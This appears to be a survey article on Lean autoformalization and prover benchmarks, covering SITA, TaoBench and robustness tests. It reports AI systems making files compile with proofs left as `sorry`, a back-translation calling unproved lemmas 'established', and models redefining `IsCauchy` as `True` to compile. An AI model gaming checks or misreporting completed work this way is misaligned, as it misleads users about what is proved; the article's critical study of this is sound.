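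*Formalization of Line Search Methods by Lean* (2026) lists the KL property among the optimization theory already formalized in Lean. That covers the definition and the theorems that assume the property, but an application also requires a proof that the objective has it. In June 2026 the README of optsuite's library still listed the definition of semialgebraic functions as planned. Until someone fills the gap, anyone applying the two-block theorem to a new function can build the missing theory, find φ directly, or add "the objective has the KL property" to the assumptions of the concrete theorem. With the last option the file compiles without any `sorry`, but the hardest condition remains unchecked.

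## SITA: a system built for this task

Li and colleagues built SITA ("structure-to-instance theorem autoformalization") to automatically write files like the one for the Lasso. They released the work in November 2025 and published it at AAAI-26, a large AI conference.

### The four parts of a structure

Li and colleagues describe an abstract theory as a structure with four parts: definitions, operations, conditions and theorems. The table shows these parts for gradient descent and what each becomes for logistic regression, a method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes. Each data point is a vector aᵢ with a label bᵢ of 1 or −1.

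| Part | Gradient descent | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions | minimize f(x) | f(x) = Σ log(1 + exp(−bᵢ⟨aᵢ, x⟩)) + λ‖x‖² |
| Operations | xₖ₊₁ = xₖ − ηₖ∇f(xₖ) | the same step, with ∇f written out as a formula |
| Conditions | f is smooth and convex, ∇f is L-Lipschitz, 0 < ηₖ < 1/L | a proof of each condition for this f |
| Theorems | convergence at a certain rate | the same rate for logistic regression |

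As in the Lasso example, instance declarations link the concrete definitions and operations to the abstract ones. The scheme is not specific to optimization. Li and colleagues also give the examples of Euclidean division, which applies to the Gaussian integers and to polynomials over a field, and graph traversal, but they tested only optimization problems.

### How SITA writes a file

SITA starts from a short description of the problem, which may contain only its name, the function to minimize and the algorithm. It also needs a template, a Lean file with the abstract definitions and theorems. Li and colleagues took their templates from Optlib.

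A language model first writes a skeleton file with all the definitions, instance declarations and theorem statements, and with `sorry` in place of the proofs. Its prompt includes the template and a finished example from the same algorithm family, with instructions to imitate the example's structure and to add no unneeded assumptions. The prompt also contains a warning, taken from the Lasso example, that multiplying a matrix by a vector produces a plain tuple, which the model may have to convert to a Euclidean vector.

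SITA then repairs the file, starting with a conventional program that applies fixed rules, for example to standardize notation and delete unused hypotheses. Lean then compiles the file, and SITA searches a store of past errors for the three closest matches to each new one. The model receives the whole file, Lean's error messages, the matching entries and the details of any library theorem involved in an error. It returns a complete corrected file, and the cycle runs up to three times. After a successful correction, a model writes a short explanation of the error and the fix, and SITA adds it to the store.

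The store held 75 errors, of which 40 were syntax errors or type mismatches and only a few came from failed proofs. In one case the model had left out a closing parenthesis. Lean's error message was about an unexpected `def`, the first word of the next definition, but the stored explanation was that a parenthesis was missing.

SITA then works on the proofs. For each `sorry`, the model receives the goal and its context and writes a whole proof at once. Failed proofs go through the same repair cycle. When the attempts run out, the model proves as much as it can and leaves `sorry` for the rest.

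If Lean still rejects the file, a program inserts `sorry` where the errors are. If that fails, the model rewrites the file into what Li and colleagues call a "harmless, error-free version". These fallbacks keep one bad proof from stopping the whole file from compiling, but they allow a file to compile with its hardest parts missing. Repair took nearly four fifths of the running time, and most of that was spent on the skeleton.

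### What counted as success

The test set has 42 problems from optimization textbooks, each paired with an algorithm whose convergence theorem is in Optlib. Twenty-six use gradient descent, the proximal gradient method or Nesterov's accelerated variant. Nine use block coordinate descent, which updates two blocks of variables in turn. The other seven use the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), which splits a problem into two parts joined by a linear constraint and uses an extra variable to enforce that constraint.

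Li and colleagues ran SITA with V3 and R1, two general-purpose models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. R1 reasons at length before it answers. For comparison, they had both models write the files without SITA. They allowed three attempts per problem.

| | Definitions | Theorem statements | Instance declarations | Whole files | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3 directly | 27.9% | 28.0% | 22.8% | 0% | 50.2 |
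| R1 directly | 62.8% | 25.6% | 25.7% | 0% | 46.0 |
| SITA with V3 | 91.0% | 86.7% | 90.8% | 27.2% | 66.1 |
| SITA with R1 | 93.8% | 95.6% | 95.4% | 57.14% | 76.9 |

The first three columns give the share of declarations that Lean accepts. Definitions must be free of `sorry`, but theorem statements and instance declarations may have `sorry` where a proof should be. A whole file counts if everything in it compiles. SITA with R1 achieved this for 24 of the 42 problems and SITA with V3 for 12, while direct generation never did. (Twelve of 42 is 28.6%. The 27.2% in the table is the average of the rates for the five families.)

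Whole files are much harder to generate than single declarations because one error makes the whole file fail. SITA's files contain about 16 definitions, lemmas and theorems on average. If each compiled with probability 0.95, independently of the others, the whole file would compile only 44% of the time. At the success rates of direct generation, a whole file would almost never compile. A faulty definition can also break every later statement that uses it. In SITA's failed files, about 91% of the definitions and statements were still correct, so a person would typically have one or two to fix.

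The comparison with direct generation has weaknesses. Li and colleagues print the prompts for SITA's stages but not the one for direct generation, so it is unclear whether the models saw the template and the example in that condition. R1's partial scores are also inconsistent, because its overall rate for definitions is 62.8% but its highest rate in any family is 48%. In both the overall results and the breakdown by family, no whole file compiled.

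### Files that compile with proofs missing

Li and colleagues report proof completion separately, counting only files that compile. Overall, SITA with R1 completed 51% of the proofs in those files.

| Family | Problems | Files that compile | Proofs completed in those files | Average length in lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 9 | 4 | 53.77% | 96 |
| Proximal gradient | 9 | 7 | 62.96% | 116 |
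| Nesterov | 8 | 5 | 63.28% | 119 |
| Block coordinate descent | 9 | 6 | 50.55% | 194 |
| ADMM | 7 | 2 | 20.00% | 121 |

Gradient descent is the simplest of the five algorithms and has the shortest files, yet fewer of its files compiled than those for block coordinate descent, which are twice as long. Li and colleagues attribute this to the functions in the gradient descent problems, many of which involve sums, exponentials and logarithms. But the families are so small that one more success would raise any of these file rates by at least 11 percentage points, and the 20% for ADMM is based on two files.

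The signal-processing file from the previous section shows that Lean code can compile without being fully proved. Six of its eight lemmas and theorems have complete proofs. The model did not prove the soft-thresholding lemma or the convexity of the weighted ‖x‖₁ penalty, which takes only the triangle inequality. The final convergence theorem depends on both. Its own proof contains no `sorry`, so a count of completed proofs would apparently include it, but Lean's `#print axioms` command would show that it relies on unproved results.

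SITA also translates finished files back into English so that people can compare them with the original problem. The translation of this file marks both lemmas as incomplete, but then lists convexity and the proximal step among the "established properties" in its proof of the final theorem.

Across all their runs, Li and colleagues collected 88 files that compile, containing 449 theorems, 222 of which have correct proofs. They do not report how many files contained no `sorry`.

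### A score for meaning, and an error that it can miss

Only the last column of the results table concerns meaning. DeepSeek-V3 rated each file in 16 rounds, with up to 20 points each for the problem, the algorithm, an explicit update rule, the supporting theory and the proofs. It was also given Lean's error messages and told to score files with more errors lower, so the score mixes faithfulness with compilation and proof completion. Direct generation scored about 50 although none of its files compiled. Li and colleagues report no systematic check by people.

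One of SITA's reported successes, the group Lasso, contains a semantic error. The group Lasso is a variant of the Lasso that penalizes the length of whole groups of coefficients. Its proximal step multiplies each group by max(1 − tλ/s, 0), where s is the group's length. In one of the two versions in the appendix, the model computes s by summing the squares of the group's entries and raising the result to the power `(1/2)`. Because the code doesn't specify a type, Lean treats 1 and 2 as natural numbers and rounds the quotient down to 0. Any number to the power 0 is 1, so s is always 1. For a group with entries (3, 4) and tλ = 2, the correct step gives (1.8, 2.4), but this code gives (0, 0).

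Li and colleagues describe this update as the exact proximal step. Lean accepts the definition because it is valid code. However, the instance declaration requires a proof that the update agrees with the abstract method. No such proof exists, so the file can compile only with `sorry` in its place. Anyone who tried to replace the `sorry` with a proof would have discovered the mistake. The model's other version uses the Euclidean norm directly and is correct.

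### Imitation and feedback

Li and colleagues also ran SITA with single components missing. Replacing the example from the same algorithm family with a general one had by far the largest effect, reducing file success from 57% (24 files) to 9.5% (4 files).

A same-family example shows the model how to arrange the classes, where to convert between vector types, which lemmas to state and how to pass them to the final theorem. Much of this carries over unchanged. In the model's file for logistic regression with an ‖x‖₁ penalty, the algorithm class has the same fields as in the Lasso file and essentially the same soft-thresholding line. The gradient is new, and the model worked it out correctly. This suggests that the models were mostly adapting an earlier application of the same theorem and would have done much worse with a theorem that nobody had yet applied in Lean.

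Without the store of past fixes, file success fell to 45.8%, while proof completion barely changed, at 49.8%. The model still saw Lean's error messages in this test, and Li and colleagues did not test SITA without them, so their results do not show how much Lean's feedback contributes by itself.

Without the separate proof stage, just as many files compiled, but proof completion dropped from 51% to 23%. Repeated attempts mattered too. After one attempt per problem, 16 files compiled and proof completion was 27%.

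Feedback during a proof may help more than feedback after it. *OptProver* (Li, Nie and colleagues, 2026) tested provers on 400 formal statements from Optlib. Three provers that write a whole proof at once solved less than 20% of them, even with 256 attempts per problem. A prover that sees the state of the proof after every step solved 32% on a budget of 32, and a version with further training, much of it on optimization, solved 55%. The provers also differ in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of feedback. One proposed explanation is that without feedback, models often fail to unfold an unfamiliar definition into a form that matches the library's lemmas. SITA's proofs depend on new definitions throughout, and its model writes each proof in one go.

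### Which conditions defeated the models

Some failures happened before there was anything to prove. For a classifier with exponential loss, the gradient has the form Aᵀd + λx. In Lean, the first term was a plain tuple and the second a Euclidean vector, so they could not be added. The skeleton prompt includes a warning about this mismatch and the store contained relevant advice, but the model still did not add the one type annotation that a person would have used to fix it.

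Another failure occurred with total variation denoising, which smooths a signal while preserving its jumps. To apply Optlib's ADMM theorem, the model had to convert a matrix into a linear map. It tried to use Mathlib's conversion function but got the syntax wrong and could not interpret the resulting error message, although the correct definition has a one-line body.

The models did well on proofs where they could combine standard facts. To show that an objective is bounded below, the model proved in one case that every term is nonnegative, and in another it added lower bounds for the separate terms. It also applied the abstract convergence theorem correctly once the lemmas were in place.

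A longer calculation defeated it. Ridge regression with variable splitting, solved by ADMM, requires a proof that the function

½‖x − c‖² + (λ/2)‖z‖² + ⟨y, x − z⟩ + (ρ/2)‖x − z‖²

has exactly one minimizer in x when y and z are fixed. Setting the gradient to zero gives x = (c + ρz − y)/(1 + ρ). The model used (c + ρ(z − y))/(1 + ρ) instead, which is the right formula for a common variant of ADMM that rescales y by a factor of ρ. Its plan was sound: rewrite the function as its minimum plus (1 + ρ)/2 times the squared distance from the minimizer. With the wrong minimizer this identity is false, and no change to the later steps could have saved the proof. Lean cannot flag the wrong formula where it first appears, because any vector is a legitimate definition. The errors show up only further down, which makes this kind of mistake hard to repair from compiler messages.

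Li and colleagues conclude that the models could prove basic properties such as boundedness and continuity but were unreliable on Lipschitz gradients and the KL property, for which Optlib lacked the theory of semialgebraic functions.

### Limits of the experiment

The problems come from textbooks, although Li and colleagues present them as research-level, and people had done much of the work in advance. The abstract theorem was already in Lean, in a library that some of the team had helped write. Each problem came with a suitable algorithm, and the prompt included a similar application. The experiment therefore did not test whether a model can find the right theorem in the literature or build missing theory. All 42 problems are from optimization, mostly with vectors as variables, and the success rates might be quite different in algebra or topology.

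SITA also gave its models less freedom than an agent would have. They could not choose to search the library or test a fragment of code, and they had three rounds of repair. Each round replaced the whole file, and SITA kept the new version even if it had more errors. Li and colleagues compared SITA only with direct generation by the same models, because they knew of no other system for the task. It is unknown whether a general coding agent with access to Lean would have matched SITA in 2025.

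Three of SITA's four authors soon moved on to building an agent. *M2F* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps an edit only if Lean's feedback shows progress, such as fewer errors or fewer remaining `sorry`s. The system turned 479 pages of mathematics, nearly all from textbooks, into about 154,000 lines of Lean with complete proofs. By November 2026, Bai, Li and colleagues had formalized 20 optimization papers with no `sorry` left in any of them (*Paper2Lean*, 2026).

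## Controlled tests: the same mathematics under different definitions

When SITA's model failed to prove a condition, the mathematics may have been too hard for it, or the definitions may have been too unfamiliar. A paired experiment can help separate these causes by giving the same prover two formal versions of the same theorem, so that a difference in success rates comes from the formal version.

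### Tao's textbook in two versions

The mathematician Terence Tao has translated his undergraduate textbook *Analysis I* into Lean. According to *Lean formalization of Analysis I*, the project's entry in Lean's package index, Reservoir, he aimed to stay as close to the book as possible, even where this meant departing from usual Lean style, and left the exercises as `sorry`. The book builds analysis from the ground up, so the Lean version has its own natural numbers, sets, sequences and real numbers, although some sections combine these with Mathlib's. Mathlib covers the same standard mathematics with different definitions.

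For the TaoBench benchmark, Taylor and colleagues took 150 of the exercises. Each needed a single Lean file containing the exercise and every definition it depends on. Importing whole chapters made the prompts too long, and language models condensing a chapter sometimes changed its meaning to make it compile. For instance, a model might define `IsCauchy`, the property of being a Cauchy sequence, as `True`, which makes every sequence a Cauchy sequence.

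Taylor and colleagues therefore used a program called JiXia to list everything an exercise refers to, directly or indirectly. An agent copied these declarations word for word from Tao's files, looked up notation that JiXia misses, and revised the result until it compiled. The agent could replace the proof of a lemma with `sorry`, but not the body of a definition.

GPT-5.1 then restated each exercise in Mathlib's terms, without introducing any new definitions. Lean checked that the statement compiled, and GPT-5.1 compared its meaning with Tao's version. The comparison failed 154 times, against 79 compilation errors, so preserving the meaning was the harder part. Three people with training in analysis and Lean divided the 150 pairs among them. They rated 108 as fully equivalent and 31 as nearly equivalent, since some of Tao's definitions have no exact counterpart in Mathlib, and they corrected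 the other 11. (Elsewhere the paper puts the number of problems that people found in the translations at 33.)

### One exercise in both versions

Backwards induction is one of the exercises. If P(m + 1) implies P(m) for every m, and P(n) is true, then P(m) is true for every m ≤ n. The Mathlib version needs only the statement:

```lean
theorem backwards_induction {n : ℕ} {P : ℕ → Prop}
    (hn : P n) (step : ∀ m, P (m + 1) → P m) :
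    ∀ m, m ≤ n → P m := by
```

Tao's version comes with its own natural numbers. In this condensed form, addition has a direct definition, where Tao uses a general recursion function:

```lean
inductive Nat where
  | zero : Nat
  | succ : Nat → Nat

postfix:100 "++" => Nat.succ

def Nat.add : Nat → Nat → Nat
  | .zero, m => m
  | .succ n, m => (Nat.add n m)++

instance : Add Nat where add := Nat.add
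instance : LE Nat where le n m := ∃ a : Nat, m = n + a

theorem backwards_induction {n : Nat} {P : Nat → Prop}
    (hn : P n) (step : ∀ m, P (m++) → P m) :
    ∀ m, m ≤ n → P m := by
```

Here a natural number is either zero or the successor `n++` of another natural number, and m ≤ n means that n = m + a for some a. The natural proof shows by induction on a that P(m + a) implies P(m). It needs two facts about addition:

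- m + 0 = m;
- m + (a++) = (m + a)++.

Neither fact holds by definition, because addition recurses on its left argument and both facts concern the right one. Each needs its own induction on m. The rest of the proof is short. If P(m + (a++)) is true, then P((m + a)++) is true, so the hypothesis `step` gives P(m + a), and the induction hypothesis then gives P(m).

Mathlib has both facts for its own natural numbers, and Lean's automation can use them. Tao's book proves them before this exercise, but the extracted file omits them because the statement compiles without them. Goedel-Prover-V2-32B proved the Mathlib version in 64 of 128 attempts and Tao's version in none.

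A prover could also derive the result for Tao's numbers from the Mathlib theorem. It would define a map from Tao's numbers to Mathlib's, prove that the map is a bijection that preserves successors and order, and then apply the theorem to the translated property. This is a smaller version of the work in the Lasso example, where `step_eq` required proving that a new definition agrees with one that an existing theorem covers.

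Mathlib's version is not always easier to prove. The squeeze theorem says that if f ≤ g ≤ h and both f and h tend to L at a point, then g does too. Tao states it with the textbook ε and δ, while Mathlib uses filters, an abstract notion that covers many kinds of limit. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B proved Tao's version twice in 128 attempts and never proved Mathlib's. Two successes are not much evidence that Tao's version is easier, but it allows a direct proof that takes the smaller of the two δs and combines the inequalities.

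### The size of the gap

Taylor and colleagues tested four specialized provers, and also tested one of them in a mode without written reasoning. Each prover made 128 attempts per exercise, writing a whole proof each time, with no feedback from Lean between attempts. The number in a prover's name is its size in billions of parameters, the values that training adjusts.

| Prover (pass@128) | Tao's definitions | Mathlib's definitions | Gap in percentage points |
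|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, without reasoning | 38.0% | 54.7% | 16.7 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 41.3% | 69.3% | 28.0 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | 37.3% | 70.7% | 33.3 |
| Kimina-Prover-8B | 22.0% | 50.0% | 28.0 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-32B | 49.3% | 72.7% | 23.3 |

The average gap is about 26 percentage points. The paper calls this a drop of 26%, but in relative terms the provers lost about 41% of their successes.

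Three general-purpose models had eight attempts per exercise:

| Model (pass@8) | Tao's definitions | Mathlib's definitions | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 52.0% | 64.7% | 12.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.0% | 60.7% | 14.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 47.3% | 70.0% | 22.7 |

GPT-5.1 solved more of Tao's versions in eight attempts than any specialized prover did in 128, although several of those provers beat it on the Mathlib versions. Model size also made more difference on Tao's versions, where the 32-billion-parameter Goedel prover outscored the 8-billion-parameter one by 12 points, compared with 2 points on the Mathlib versions. The ability to work with unfamiliar definitions therefore seems partly separate from skill at proving theorems in Mathlib, and testing on the Mathlib versions alone would not have shown this.

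### Unfamiliar definitions or missing lemmas

The gap in average success rate between Tao's and Mathlib's versions grows with the number of definitions that come with an exercise. For the 35 exercises with no definitions, the average success rates were 67.1% on Tao's versions and 68.1% on Mathlib's. For the 34 exercises with ten or more, the rates were 6.4% on Tao's and 53.4% on Mathlib's. Taylor and colleagues conclude that the provers cannot reliably use definitions that differ from those in their training data, even when the prompt includes those definitions.

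The gap is also concentrated in set theory, which supplies 64 of the 150 exercises. Tao defines sets quite differently from Mathlib. The five prover configurations in the first table together solved 194 fewer of Tao's versions than of Mathlib's, and set theory accounts for 161 of that difference. On the other 86 exercises, the average gap was about 8 points. In the chapters on real numbers and continuous functions, the provers did slightly better with Tao's definitions. The overall 26-point gap therefore depends heavily on the mix of exercises.

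Taylor and colleagues also ran the provers on Tao's statements without the accompanying definitions:

| Prover | Solved with definitions | Solved without |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, without reasoning | 57 | 41 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 62 | 44 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | 56 | 41 |
| Kimina-Prover-8B | 33 | 30 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-32B | 74 | 46 |

They describe the drop as relatively modest. Most of the exercises that provers still solved had either no special definitions or definitions close to Mathlib's, and some proofs used Mathlib's constructions to avoid the main difficulty. But the largest prover lost 28 of its 74 successes, so it must have benefited from the definitions. Kimina-Prover, the weakest, hardly benefited from them.

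The versions differ in which lemmas are available as well as in how familiar the definitions are. As the backwards induction example shows, a prover working with Tao's definitions lacks the lemmas that Mathlib would supply and has to prove them again. The extraction kept what a statement needs to compile, and Taylor and colleagues left the choice of other useful material to future work. A student who reaches the same exercise in the book can cite everything before it. The provers also had a limit of 8,192 tokens (words or pieces of words) of reasoning per attempt, which matters more when the proof is longer. The experiment does not show how much of the gap would remain if the provers had the book's lemmas.

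A larger dataset, TaoAnalysisBench, could help answer that. Its page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, describes 593 exercises in three versions but gives no results. Two versions correspond to Taylor and colleagues' pair. The third keeps Tao's definitions but imports his files and marks about 1,500 of their lemmas for use by Lean's automation. If a prover did well on this version and badly on the plain textbook one, its main problem would have been missing lemmas.

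### Rewriting a statement within Mathlib

A much milder change keeps Mathlib's definitions and rewrites only the statement, for example by reordering the terms of an equation. In *What are the Right Symmetries for Formal Theorem Proving?*, Olejniczak, Dimitrov and colleagues (2026) gave each of the 488 problems in miniF2F between 5 and 15 rewritten versions. Lean checked a proof that each version is equivalent to the original, and people removed versions that changed the mathematical content. This guarantee of equivalence is stricter than TaoBench's.

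With 64 attempts per problem, three specialized provers solved between 2 and 4 percentage points fewer problems when they received a randomly chosen rewritten version of each problem instead of the original. This drop is far smaller than TaoBench's 26 points, though the problems and most of the provers are different. Results on individual problems sometimes changed much more. On some problems, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 failed all 64 attempts on the original and succeeded in all 16 on a rewritten version.

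With 64 attempts per problem, the same prover lost 4.2 points on the validation problems, which developers use to choose between versions of a model, and 2.0 points on the test problems. Olejniczak and colleagues take the larger loss on validation problems as a sign that the prover relies on surface patterns from model selection. As a partial remedy, they divided the same 64 attempts among eight versions of each test problem, which raised DeepSeek-Prover-V2's score from 66.8% on the originals alone to 68.8%.

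Rewriting can also require some new mathematics. In *MathAdv*, Yuan, Sehwag and colleagues (2026) had experts reformulate 30 university mathematics problems. One original problem is to prove that the weighted averages of three given points fill a certain triangle. The reformulated problem is to prove that this triangle is the smallest convex set containing the points. To get from one to the other, a prover must also know or show that the weighted averages form the smallest convex set containing the points.

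Goedel-Prover-V2 solved six originals whose reformulations it failed, and no reformulations whose originals it failed. If both directions were equally likely, a split this uneven would occur about 1 time in 32. GPT-5.4 had two cases in one direction and one in the other, which is no evidence of a difference. The provers solved so few problems in the whole benchmark (21.9% at best) that 30 pairs give only a rough comparison.

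### Changing only the names

A model that sees `add_comm` in a prompt can guess from the name alone that the lemma is a + b = b + a. *Evaluating the Architectural Reasoning Capabilities of LLM Provers* (Li, 2026) tests how much models depend on such clues. It uses the Natural Number Game, an online introduction to Lean in which players build up arithmetic from basic axioms. The game's 68 theorems cover topics such as addition, powers and inequalities.

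Li scrambled the names of all definitions, operators, axioms and theorems at six levels, from no change to completely random strings. Each character had about a 2% chance of substitution at the second level and about 28% at the fourth, and insertions and deletions changed the names further. Each prompt contained the definitions and axioms, all the earlier theorems and a list of allowed tactics, which are Lean's proof commands. Each model tried every theorem five times at every level, and Lean checked the proofs.

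| Model | p-value for success rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.024 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0001 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.157 |
| GPT-5 | 0.086 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 0.308 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing differences between the levels at least this large if the names had no effect. At the usual threshold of 0.05, renaming significantly lowered the success rates of GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Li found no significant change for the other three models, which reason at length before answering, and concludes that they are robust. That conclusion is a little strong, because a test with five runs per level can miss a small drop and GPT-5's result is not far from the threshold. All five models took significantly longer to answer when the names were scrambled.

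The game also defines its own natural numbers instead of using Mathlib's, and its definitions resemble those in Tao's second chapter. Yet three of the five models handled even random names well, perhaps because the prompts supplied every earlier theorem. This is consistent with missing lemmas causing part of the gap in TaoBench. However, the game is easier than most of Tao's exercises, and renaming leaves its logical structure intact. A model could in principle recognize ordinary arithmetic under the new names, although Li saw no model do so in its answers.

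### Rewording the written proof

The experiments so far start from formal statements, but someone who formalizes a paper starts from prose, and two authors may write the same proof quite differently. *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4* (Gui, Yang and Shi, 2026) uses 744 problems with written proofs, 244 from miniF2F and 500 from MATH-500, a set of contest-style problems. Two language models each paraphrased every problem and its proof twice, once freely and once as numbered steps, which gave five wordings of each problem including the original.

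Seven models translated every wording into Lean. A translation counted as correct if Lean accepted it and a language model judged both the statement and the proof to match the text. Human checks agreed with this judge on 94 of 100 statements and 90 of 100 proofs.

Gui and colleagues also made 2,637 small edits, such as changing one number or reversing one inequality, often making the proof wrong. A faithful translation should contain the same change, since otherwise nobody could use it to find errors in the written proof. The table gives the results for miniF2F. Its last two columns show how often a model kept a changed number, counting only outputs where the judge could tell.

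| Model | Correct, original wording | Correct, four paraphrases | Kept a change in the proof | Kept a change in the statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimina-Prover-RL-1.7B | 9.4% | 8.6–11.5% | 7.3% | 82.9% |
| Kimina-Prover-Distill-8B | 19.3% | 16.0–19.7% | 5.3% | 75.0% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 1.2% | 7.4–12.7% | 8.3% | 66.3% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | 1.2% | 2.5–4.1% | 10.1% | 58.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 17.2% | 18.9–22.5% | 4.1% | 22.8% |
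| ProofBridge | 21.3% | 17.6–19.7% | 39.4% | 78.6% |
| ProofFlow | 9.0% | 6.1–9.8% | 32.6% | 52.8% |

Paraphrasing helped some models and hurt others, but much of the variation is chance, because each figure comes from one output per problem. Gui and colleagues checked this by drawing eight outputs per input from three of the models. Two ProofBridge outputs for the same miniF2F text differed in correctness 18.4% of the time, and outputs for two different wordings of a problem differed 20.1% of the time. Across the three models and both datasets, changing the wording raised this rate by 0.2 to 1.7 points, so wording has a small effect on these models.

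The edits had a much larger effect. In one written proof, "Rewrite 4 as 2²" was changed to "Rewrite 4 as 5²", but ProofBridge still wrote 2² in Lean. ProofBridge and ProofFlow, the two systems built for translating proofs, kept more of the changes than the others but still restored the original more than half the time. All seven models were more likely to keep a change in the statement than one in the proof, presumably because the rest of the translation has to agree with the statement.

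The models seem to write the usual proof even when the text differs from it, which is a risk for research papers that use a standard word in a nonstandard sense. The test is harsh, however, because the prompt asked for Lean code that compiles, and after many of the edits a faithful translation could not compile without a `sorry`.

### Agents and compiler feedback

Most of the provers in these experiments are small, and nearly all wrote each proof in one go. A prover that sees the proof state after every step might be less sensitive to how a statement is written. Olejniczak and colleagues argue that such provers have an advantage in principle, since many different statements lead to the same proof state. Taylor and colleagues tested two such provers, which solved 69% and 70% of the Mathlib versions. The provers could not be tested on Tao's versions because the software that connects them to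 Lean did not support the required release.

Agents work under conditions even further from those of these tests. An agent could have compiled an attempt at backwards induction, seen that Lean could not simplify m + 0, and proved the missing lemma. Yuan and colleagues' results suggest some benefit, since OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.4, solved 21 problems that the same model had failed without tools. However, most of its proofs were short, and only seven built a chain of three or more intermediate results. It solved none of the topology problems, and the comparison of originals with reformulations did not include Codex.

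*CAM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of textbook problems in applied mathematics, also found that agents beat single-pass provers but left many problems unsolved. By November 2026, Arnal and colleagues were instructing their agents to build any theory that Mathlib lacks, which TaoBench's provers had to do within a single answer.

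## Benchmarks from research mathematics and from contests

Comparing a system's scores on two benchmarks shows roughly how much harder one kind of material is for it. In 2025 the gap between contest problems and research mathematics was large. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, one of the provers in the TaoBench experiments, solved 75.6% of miniF2F with 32 attempts per problem, but only about a tenth of a set of theorems from working Lean projects, even with 128 attempts.

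### Contest benchmarks in 2026

miniF2F no longer separates strong provers from one another. Seed-Prover had missed only one of its test problems in 2025, and Requena, Letson and colleagues (2026), in *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving*, credit AlphaProof with saturating it too.

PutnamBench, which has 658 problems, remained difficult for a little longer. *TheoremBench* (Pham, Karimov and colleagues, 2026) gives a 13% success rate for a strong prover from before large agents. Requena and colleagues report 56% for AlphaProof and 70% for Hilbert, an open-source system that splits a theorem into subgoals and proves them separately. Hilbert reached 70% with 1,840 attempts per problem and 45.9% with a single attempt. Aleph Prover, from the company Logical Intelligence, led the public ranking, but the company has not published a detailed description of the system.

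Requena and colleagues also tested which parts of an agent matter on contest problems. They started with Claude Opus 4.5 writing whole proofs for 100 PutnamBench problems and added one component at a time. More independent attempts barely helped on the hardest problems. Returning Lean's error messages to the model gave the largest gain, and letting it keep notes on its failed attempts gave the next largest. Tools for searching Mathlib and the web helped least.

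### Theorems from working Lean projects: RLMEval

Many large Lean projects have a blueprint, a document that states each main step in ordinary mathematical language and links it to the corresponding Lean theorem. *RLMEval* (Poiroux, Bosselut and Kunčak, 2025) uses the blueprints of six projects to collect 613 theorems, each with a written proof and a formal statement. Auxiliary lemmas that the blueprints do not mention make up more than 70% of all theorems in five of the six projects. Their proofs average 6.6 lines, compared with 16.6 for the blueprint theorems.

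One of the 613 theorems is about entropy, which measures the uncertainty of a random variable. If X and Y are conditionally independent given Z, then

H[X, Y, Z] = H[X, Z] + H[Y, Z] − H[Z].

The blueprint's proof consists only of the remark that this is immediate from two earlier results. The first is that the conditional mutual information I[X : Y | Z] is zero under this kind of independence. The second expresses that quantity through entropies, and the chain rule H[X | Z] = H[X, Z] − H[Z] then turns the resulting equation into the one above. The human-written Lean proof is only a few lines long, but nearly every lemma it cites has conditions. For example, the chain rule for the pair (X, Y) requires a proof that the pair is measurable.

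Poiroux and colleagues gave five models the formal statement, the written proof and the preceding part of the Lean file. In normal mode they removed the auxiliary lemmas from that file, so a model had to prove any it needed. In easy mode they kept the lemmas. The table gives the results of the best model, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, as theorem counts calculated from the published percentages.

| Project | Theorems | Average human proof, in lines | Solved, normal mode | Solved, easy mode |
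|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem, exponent 3 | 84 | 8.8 | 27 | 27 |
| Lower bounds in statistical testing | 124 | 11.2 | 13 | 28 |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 52 | 12.8 | 6 | 12 |
| Prime number theorem | 99 | 16.7 | 3 | 14 |
| Polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture | 144 | 23.2 | 3 | 7 |
| Carleson's theorem | 110 | 27.0 | 3 | 4 |

The headline figure of 10.3% is the average of the six normal-mode rates. Counted by theorem, the model solved 55 of 613, or 9.0%.

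Across five of the six projects, the model solved 28 theorems without the auxiliary lemmas and 65 with them. In the sixth, the exponent-3 project, the lemmas account for only 16% of the theorems, and the two modes gave the same result. The written proofs helped much less. Removing them lowered the average normal-mode rate only from 10.3% to 8.8%. Some of these proofs are as terse as the entropy example, so they give a model little to follow.

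The model's successful proofs averaged 6 lines, so it mostly solved theorems that have short proofs. But the test also limited four of the five models, including this one, to 1,024 tokens for the answer and 4,096 for the prompt and answer together. No model had more than about seven billion parameters, and all of them wrote each proof in one go.

Poiroux and colleagues thought that even the 671-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 would probably not score high. Other kinds of system were improving faster. Two of the six projects have as their goals the prime number theorem and Fermat's Last Theorem, which Math Inc. and Anthropic had formalized by September 2026.

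### Graduate algebra: FATE-H and FATE-X

*FATE* (Jiang, He and colleagues, 2025) introduces two benchmarks, FATE-H and FATE-X, of 100 algebra problems each. Nearly twenty postdocs and PhDs in algebra collected 400 candidates from textbooks, qualifying exams, research papers and the Stacks Project, an online reference work. Five Lean specialists then formalized half of them, and two reviewers checked the results. FATE-H is at the level of honors or graduate courses, and FATE-X is at or above the level of PhD qualifying exams. In FATE-X, 38 problems use concepts that Mathlib lacked, and their formal statements include definitions of those concepts.

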